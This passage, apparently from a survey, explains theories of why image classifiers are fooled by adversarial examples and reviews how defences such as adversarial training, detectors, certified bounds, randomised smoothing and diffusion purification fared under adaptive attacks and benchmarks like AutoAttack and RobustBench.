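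With the true θ as weights, the same attack would lower the score by only 5,000, leaving it safely positive. The weights don't need to match θ exactly. Averaging ten examples reduces the weights' average size to about 1.5, and the classifier then withstands the attack more than 99% of the time.

In this model, evidence is spread thinly over many noisy inputs, a situation that Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits left out. The model also predicts that more data should help, as it did for Gilmer and colleagues' simpler network. But the problem is artificial, and the result gives only the rate at which the required amount of data grows. We can't use it to work out how many photographs an ImageNet classifier would need, or whether more of them would be enough.

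### Useful patterns that people don't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that classifiers are often responding correctly to real patterns in the data that people don't notice, whereas the explanations above all treat adversarial examples as a failure of some kind. Training rewards accuracy alone, so nothing in it favors ears and tails over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

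They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change r within the budget:

E[min over r of y · f(x + r)] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change to the image.

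To test the idea, they built a training set that looked almost entirely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on ordinary images.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and add a small perturbation that makes the classifier report it.
3. Label the altered image as the target class. A picture that people see as a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new classifier from scratch on these images and labels.
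5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new one should learn nothing useful about real cats. The table shows the new classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
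| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strictest test. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns from visible shapes will call an ordinary dog a cat and be wrong nearly every time. The network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned information about the target classes from the perturbations.

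Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. For each training image, they adjusted a randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same activations for both in its last hidden layer. The resulting images mainly kept the features that this network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way, without adversarial examples, was fairly robust on the ordinary test set. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead of the adversarially trained one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training data therefore affects robustness even when the training method stays the same.

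The theory would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will often do so in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered images made using a ResNet-50. As the theory predicts, the designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, although five designs are a small sample.

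### Bugs as well as features

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered other researchers' comments on the paper in *Discussion and Author Responses*. One comment, by Gabriel Goh, concerned the random targets. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. Assigning labels at random removes the feature's correlation with them, but the attack moves the feature slightly towards each new label. This restores a weak correlation, from which a network could learn a perfectly visible feature. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was why they had also used fixed targets. With a fixed target, a dog relabelled "cat" has a value of −0.9, which still indicates a dog.

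In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), Eric Wallace suggested that the new classifier was simply copying the old one through its mistakes, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the old classifier's features pass to the new one, but argued that this supports their theory, because the new classifier could not do well on real images if those features were useless.

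A stronger challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made adversarial examples that fooled one network but were designed not to fool others. For a source class y and a target class t, his attack minimises

lossₜ(x′) on the attacked network + the average of loss_y(x′) on ten other networks

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target, while the second keeps the other networks on the correct label. Any change that adds real evidence for the target should raise the second term, so the attack avoids such changes.

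Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, changing each label to the next class in the list. In the table, "true labels" shows how often the new network correctly classified ordinary images. "Shifted labels" shows how often it gave the next class instead, as a network would if it had learned from the visible content.

| Attack | Norm | Transfer to a new network | True labels | Shifted labels |
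|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack | L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both attacks made the original network predict the target class at least 98.6% of the time. But the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from Nakkiran's images. These images are bugs in the sense that they exploit flaws in one trained network.

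He also built a dataset with no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can label such images correctly even when each pixel changes by up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet-18 fitted nearly all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, but a change of 0.01 could make it misclassify almost every test image. It had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

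Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that many do and that fixing bugs would not remove those. They also took the failure of Nakkiran's images to transfer as further evidence that transfer is linked to useful features. That seems right, since those images neither transferred nor contained useful features.

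*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* also argued that networks trained with fixed targets prefer non-robust features to robust ones. Nakkiran's results with ordinary projected gradient descent support this only under the L2 norm, where the new network gave the true label more often than the shifted one. The reverse was true by a wide margin under L-infinity.

Later papers have questioned what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated patterns in the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a harder test of usefulness, whether a network can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone, and concludes that it can't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not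 Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that directly use non-robust features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

### Do the perturbations affect people?

If some perturbations contain real evidence for the target class, people might respond to them slightly too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They made perturbations that fooled many networks, and showed volunteers the perturbed pictures for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a scrambled image. The volunteers then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. When the picture showed neither class, the perturbation still influenced which one they chose.

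These were large perturbations, and the volunteers had little time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class, and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness steps.

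The effect was small, and people can show a preference in a forced choice that is too weak to change what they think the picture shows. Nobody in these experiments mistook a clear photograph of a vase for a cat, as a network does. But the results suggest that adversarial perturbations are not always meaningless to people, which is consistent with the suggestion that non-robust features are mixed up with visible ones.

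### More features than dimensions

A newer explanation is based on how networks store features. Researchers who study the insides of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the layer can store many more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then also slightly activates the features that overlap with it, an effect called interference.

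Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. An ordinary image strongly activates only a few of them, and the network can learn to ignore the small amount they add to the cat feature. An attacker can raise all 50 by 0.1, which adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The perturbation would look like noise because the 50 features may be unrelated to cats and to each other.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) first tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These models store more features in superposition when features are rarely active. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, varying the share of active features from 100% down to 10%. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped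 where models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect, whether making a model more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features that the toy models stored per hidden unit, and in one comparison the ordinary model had about twice as much average interference as the robust one. However, the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis suspect that robustness depends on how the overlaps between features are arranged as well as on how much the features overlap.

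To study superposition in a real network, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. Nobody knows the true list of features in such a network, so they estimated superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a long list of features and try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few of them. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but adversarial training might also simplify activations in some other way that makes them easier to rebuild.

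In a second test on ResNet-18, projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack raised it only to 128. The large increase fits the idea that attacks activate many overlapping features, but the one-step result suggests that an attack doesn't have to activate many more of them at that stage.

In the toy models, Gorton and Lewis changed superposition and saw robustness change. The most important experiment would be to do the same in ResNet-18, but they had no way to change superposition directly there, so they could only compare networks with different robustness. This comparison shows that adversarial training probably reduces superposition, but it doesn't show that reducing superposition would make the network robust.

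In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a simple artificial task to test whether overlap between a network's features causes adversarial examples. When the network had fewer internal dimensions than classes, the perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. When it had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the inputs were unrelated, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features the same way.

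They then trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the output. For CIFAR-10, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how each attack would change the scores of the other eight classes. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. These experiments change superposition in an image classifier, but they measure the pattern of the attacks, not whether the network becomes easier to fool. The two-dimensional networks were also much less accurate on ordinary images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%.

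Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the class directions overlapped little, so interference in the final layer can't explain all the successful attacks. Features may also overlap in earlier layers, however. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

### Which explanations can be true together?

The linearity and superposition explanations are easy to combine. Near-linear behaviour lets many small changes add up, and the overlaps between features help determine which changes have the most effect. For this reason, Stevinson and colleagues describe their account as a refinement of the one by Goodfellow and colleagues.

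Boundary tilting is compatible with explaining adversarial examples as either bugs or features. When a boundary tilts along a direction in which the data vary little but which helps to predict the class, the classifier is using something like a non-robust feature. If the direction only helps it fit the training set, the tilt is a bug. More data should reduce this second kind of tilt, as the sample-size argument suggests, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the first.

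Superposition is also consistent with the relabelling experiment. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations work by activating mixtures of useful features, so a new network can learn about real images from them. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a non-robust feature's fragility to the pattern in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on whether the network stores it separately from others. If superposition is the cause, a larger network with less overlap between features might therefore be more robust, which the theory of Ilyas and colleagues gives no reason to expect.

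The explanations conflict mainly when someone claims that one of them is complete. Overfitting can't be the whole cause, because networks can learn real classes from adversarial perturbations. Useful features can't be the whole cause either, because Nakkiran's images contain almost none that another network can learn. He made these images and the transferable ones against the same kind of network, with the same data and the same limits on the perturbations. The attacker's choice of method can therefore determine which weakness an adversarial example exploits.

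## Which defences held up, and how was that tested?

A defence may stop every attack its designers tried only because those attacks were unsuited to it. A better test is an adaptive attack, built against that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Most defences published before 2020 failed such tests, but adversarial training and defences with a mathematical proof of robustness held up.

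### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. The method trains one network to classify images, then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities. During training, the softmax divides every logit by a "temperature" such as 100. After training, the temperature is set back to 1. They reported that the defence cut the success rate of their saliency-map attack on an MNIST network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

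Training divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large to produce ordinary probabilities. Once the temperature is back at 1, logits of 200, 100 and 0 give the last class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The leading class gets a probability of exactly 1. Small changes to the pixels no longer alter either number, so an attack that relies on the gradient of the probabilities gets a gradient of zero.

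A distilled network's logits still change with the pixels. Carlini and Wagner's attack works on the margin between logits, and it reached the chosen class in every attempt on distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. High-confidence adversarial images made against an ordinary network also transferred to the distilled one.

### Ten detectors

A detector tries to reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these, taken from seven papers, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Several were second networks that had learned to tell altered images from ordinary ones. To attack such a pair, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra class, "adversarial", whose logit is

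(d + 1) · (max over j of zⱼ)

where d is the detector's score, positive for images it would reject. If the highest ordinary logit is 4 and d is 0.1, the extra class gets 4.4 and the image is rejected. If d is −0.2, the extra class gets 3.2 and the image passes. A normal targeted attack on the merged network therefore has to fool both parts.

Another detector looked for variation along directions in which ordinary images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST because the digits have black borders and the attacks had brightened some border pixels. It found nothing useful on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border. The most resistant of the ten detectors switched off random units in the network and measured how much the answers varied. It forced the attacker to make larger changes to the image, but it too failed against an attack designed for it.

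### How a defence can hide its gradient

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to an attacker, for example because it is too small, is too noisy or points the wrong way. The designer may not intend this.

Suppose a defence in the four-pixel example rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent leaves the image unchanged. But the sign step of 0.2 still moves every rounded pixel by 0.2 and puts the target class 0.3 ahead, so the adversarial example is as close to the original image as it was without the defence.

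*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gave attackers a way around such steps. Its method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the image through the real defence but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function that behaves similarly. For rounding, the attacker can leave the step out of the gradient calculation. In the example, this recovers the weights (2, −1, 1, −2), and the attack proceeds as before.

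Some defences add randomness, so the gradient differs from run to run. The attacker can average the gradient over many runs, as in expectation over transformation. Other defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can replace this chain with an approximation.

Masked gradients can also distort measures that involve no attack. CLEVER uses gradients to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a network, and its score was meant to be a lower bound. The 2018 paper shows that the score can be too high when the gradient is masked.

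There are some warning signs. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) applies three checks that it credits to Athalye and colleagues:

- An attack with access to the model should do better than images transferred from another model.
- An attack with many small steps should do better than one with a single step.
- Accuracy should fall to zero once the attacker may make large enough changes.

A defence that fails any of these checks is probably obscuring the gradient that the attack relies on. Passing all three is weaker evidence that the defence is robust, because a defence can obscure part of its gradient and still pass.

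### Nine defences, then thirteen more

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that had just been accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack |
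|---|---|---|
| Encoding each pixel as a row of thresholds | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Resizing and padding at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Removing activations at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detecting unusual patterns of activations | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Replacing the image with a GAN's closest match | MNIST | 55% |
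| Adversarial training, partly on another network's adversarial images | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The last two defences did not hide their gradients. The rows aren't directly comparable because the perturbation budgets differed. The 15% was measured with a budget about half as large as the one used for the 47%.

*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) retested several defences that process the image before classifying it, and a standard set of strong attacks again reduced their accuracy to 0%. It also estimated how rare the successful perturbations were, and concluded that these defences did more than hide gradients. Some seem to have removed part of the perturbations that would otherwise work, but an attacker needs only one.

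By 2020 designers knew they were expected to try adaptive attacks, and many did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen defences from leading conferences. One of them, k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which units are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any one point poorly predicts the output nearby. Averaging over many nearby points recovers the overall direction. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, an adaptive attack left one version of this defence with 0.16% robust accuracy, even with adversarial training.

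Tramèr and colleagues had to work out which part of each of the thirteen defences to attack, and they doubted that anyone could automate this. They found no single new trick that worked on all thirteen.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on one-step adversarial examples. Madry and colleagues put the idea in a general form in 2017. Write θ for the network's weights:

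minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of loss_y(x + r) ]

The inner problem is the attacker's, who looks for the worst change within the budget. The outer problem is the designer's, who looks for weights that keep even that worst loss low. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Run several steps of untargeted projected gradient descent to raise the loss for the correct class.
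3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels.
4. Update the weights, discard the altered images, and attack the updated network with the next batch.

For a linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly. In the four-pixel example, the source class leads by 0.9 and the absolute weights add up to 6, so a budget of 0.1 can reduce the lead by at most 0.6, leaving 0.3 in the worst case. If the weights were half as large and the initial lead were the same, the source class would still lead by 0.6 in the worst case, so training on the worst case favours a model with smaller weights.

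The worst-case perturbation for a deep network can't be computed exactly in practice, so adversarial training depends on the attack coming close to it. Madry and colleagues ran their attack from many random starting points, and it kept ending at similar losses. They took this as evidence that a better gradient attack was unlikely to find much higher ones.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of ordinary test digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest white-box version of their attack. The next table gives their results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness steps.

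| Training | No attack | One gradient-sign step | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row is a clear case of gradient masking, because the network had learned to make single steps uninformative. It did better under the one-step attack than with no attack, but the iterative attack fooled it every time.

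The iterative version lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. It was also slow, because each weight update came after seven attack steps and took about eight times the usual computation. But its results have lasted through years of better attacks. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% accuracy under attack, less than two points below the original figure.

### Proofs instead of attacks

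A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe. A certified defence computes a lower limit on the correct class's lead over the other classes that holds for every allowed change to the image. If the limit is above zero, none of those changes can produce an adversarial example. The lead of 0.3 in the linear example is such a limit.

One method for deep networks tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, layer by layer. Suppose two units can each lie between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer computes their difference. The method gives that unit a range from −1 to 1, even if the first two units always rise and fall together and the true difference stays near zero. Because the method ignores such connections, the ranges grow wider than necessary with each layer, and the proof may fail even for a robust network. Training can keep the ranges narrow, but this restricts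 what the network can learn.

One network on RobustBench, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020), shows how much accuracy a provable defence can lose on unaltered images. When each CIFAR-10 pixel can change by up to 8 brightness steps, the proof covers 32.24% of test images and the best known attack leaves 32.64% correct, so the proof is almost as tight as it could be. Without any attack, though, the network is right only 44.73% of the time, which is only slightly better than Madry and colleagues' network does under attack.

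A certificate also covers only specified types of change, so Song and colleagues' generated digits could fool certified classifiers without contradicting the proofs.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a proof that works for a network of any size, because it treats the network as a sealed box. Take any classifier f and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier reports the class that f gives most often for these noisy copies. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

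R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the smoothed label, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

Moving the image by a distance s moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by s. The classifier that loses the top class fastest is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and for it the top class's probability falls from p_A to

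Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s / σ)

In the example, moving the image by 0.3 lowers the leading class's share from 90% to 75% at worst, and moving it by 0.64 lowers that share to 50%, where the runner-up can tie. Every other classifier does at least as well.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from as many as 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. This limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above about 0.99993. For σ = 0.5, that gives a radius of 1.9. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

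On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier labelled 49% of test images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. That radius is larger than the average change of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed to make an undefended ImageNet network give any wrong label, but it is still small. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.5 alters each value by a third of a brightness step.

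### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Because the broken defences had shown how much a test's result depends on who runs it, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of APGD, a refined form of projected gradient descent. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

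One of the APGD versions uses a loss that would have revealed the weakness of distillation as a defence. It divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 1/2, and so do 200, 100 and 0, so inflating the logits doesn't weaken the attack. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models, and in all cases but one they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

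RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Its maintainers also ask for adaptive attacks, and list the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure.

The two figures are the same or nearly the same for most entries, but far apart for some. For example, a k-winners-take-all network keeps 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% after more runs of Square Attack. Four entries with ordinary accuracy of 89% or more have robust accuracy below 1.4%.

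Two add-ons for networks that are already robust show the limits of a fixed test. MeanSparse replaces activations close to their average with the average, which creates flat stretches much as rounding does. The other passes the network's features through a neural differential equation. The table, compiled from the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards, compares each base network with and without its add-on.

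| Add-on and images | Base network | With add-on, AutoAttack | With add-on, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equation, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each add-on seemed to improve its base network until it faced a stronger test. MeanSparse's improvement disappeared under APGD with BPDA, and the differential equation's disappeared after adding images transferred from the base network to the test. By these figures, all four networks performed slightly better without the add-on.

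Thorough tests also take a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, because making one adversarial example takes dozens of passes through the network. The smaller sample made its figures about half a percentage point too high. Software mistakes can cause larger errors. Cinà and colleagues found that some public implementations of attacks crashed or mixed up the numbering of the labels.

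### The best results so far

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 brightness steps, robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since Madry and colleagues' network.

| Work | Extra training images | No attack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
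| *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) | real photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) | real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

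All six used some form of adversarial training. Much of the later progress came from more data, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. The leading network had 6,000 synthetic images for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images. With 100 million synthetic images, even a small network, PreActResNet-18, reached 58.50%, well above the much larger network of 2017.

Larger networks and more training data may not improve robustness much further. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the leading network, fitted curves to the effect of both on robustness. The curves levelled off near 90%, and reaching that level would take an impractical amount of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still placed their network first in June 2026.

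The leading network mislabels about 26% of images at this budget, including 6% that it mislabels without any attack. Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as an error, so no known attack can make the network choose a particular wrong class on more than about 26% of images.

Tests on ImageNet usually let an attack change each pixel by up to 4 brightness steps. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists 62.12% as the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, from a network with 78.80% ordinary accuracy. That network uses MeanSparse and was tested with AutoAttack alone, so the robust figure may be too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% under AutoAttack for a network with a billion parameters, trained on a collection of a billion images. Compared with earlier networks that were also trained only against L-infinity attacks, it scored about 13 percentage points higher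 against L1 attacks and 14 points higher against L2 attacks. Similar training on web pictures produced the robust encoder that protected LLaVA.

Training a strong ImageNet network takes a lot of computation, even without a billion images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes two large networks trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps per image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so the attack steps and weight updates together require roughly 1.5 billion forward and backward passes per network.

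Bunzel mainly examines how much defences reduce ordinary accuracy, which papers on defences seldom measure against an undefended network. He compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and with the most accurate ordinary network on record.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean robust accuracy | Points below a similar network | Points below the best network |
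|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8 steps | 98 | 53.4% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8 steps | 38 | 32.1% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4 steps | 30 | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

About half of the comparisons with a similar network use a related design, because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the others change by at most about half a point. The averages also include old and broken defences. The ten most robust ImageNet models are about 13 points below the best ordinary network, but that network was trained on far more data, so the comparison with similar networks is a better measure of how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy.

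Defences rank differently depending on how large a perturbation is allowed, so Scionis and colleagues propose scoring each defence by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. They divide this by the area for a hypothetical defence that matches the best real defence on each image. The score still depends on the norm used to measure perturbations, and standard leaderboards don't test robustness to changes in only a few pixels.

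### Diffusion models as a defence

Diffusion models produced the synthetic images behind the recent CIFAR-10 records, and researchers have also used them within the defence itself. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) added enough noise to each incoming image to mask any small perturbation, removed the noise with a diffusion model, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. They reported about 70% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps, close to the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

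Purification is random and passes the image through a long chain of steps, two of the features that had misled earlier testers. Computing the gradient through the whole chain takes a lot of memory, so the first tests used approximations. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim attacked a shorter version of the chain, averaged the gradients over many random runs, and brought robust accuracy down to about 50%. That is still far higher than an undefended network's, and the classifier needs no adversarial training, but the defence was no longer near the record for robust accuracy.

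A diffusion model can also supply the features for a classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to an image, ran it through a diffusion model with fixed weights, and took the activations from one block of the network. They then trained only a small classifier on those activations. This takes little compute, but they acknowledge that the results fall short of the best adversarially trained networks.

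Their tests make even the reported robustness doubtful. The table shows three of their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Classifier on diffusion features | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | APGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, less noise | 81% | 81.3% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 4% |
| Linear, more noise | 77% | 77.4% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Attention layer, most noise | 73% | 73.8% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 56% |

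AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of both linear classifiers, which had looked robust, to 5% or less. The attention classifier's 56% accuracy under AutoAttack is unreliable, because AutoAttack includes APGD, which alone had reduced it to 44.4%. A series of attacks can't do worse than one of its members on the same images. AutoAttack's figures are all whole percentages, which may mean that the researchers ran it on a small sample. The noise may also have made the attacks less effective.

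Ten steps of projected gradient descent had no effect on any of these classifiers. Yagoda and colleagues report only this attack for ImageNet, where it did lower accuracy, from 61.9% to 46.3% for a linear classifier and from 74.3% to 39.0% for one with an attention layer. A stronger attack would probably lower accuracy further. In their object detection tests, one adversarially trained detector scored 57.0 without an attack and 57.2 with one, which again suggests that the attack wasn't working.

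Diffusion models have been more dependable when combined with randomised smoothing. Smoothing needs a classifier that can cope with noise, and diffusion models are very good at removing it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues placed an existing diffusion model in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and removed the noise from each noisy copy in a single step. With no new training, they certified 71% of test images against L2 changes of up to 0.5, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 49%. The guarantee comes from the smoothing formula and the count of labels, so it doesn't depend on whether an attacker can compute the diffusion model's gradient.

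## Was resistance to small changes the right goal?

In nearly all the standard tests of defences, the attacker starts with an existing image and can change it only within a strict limit. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that hardly any real attackers work under these rules. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used them, although much of that work claimed to improve security.

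### What attackers are free to submit

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the constraints on their input:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect.
- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker receives an image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks real to a person.
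- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that carries the required content, such as the advertisement in a spam message.
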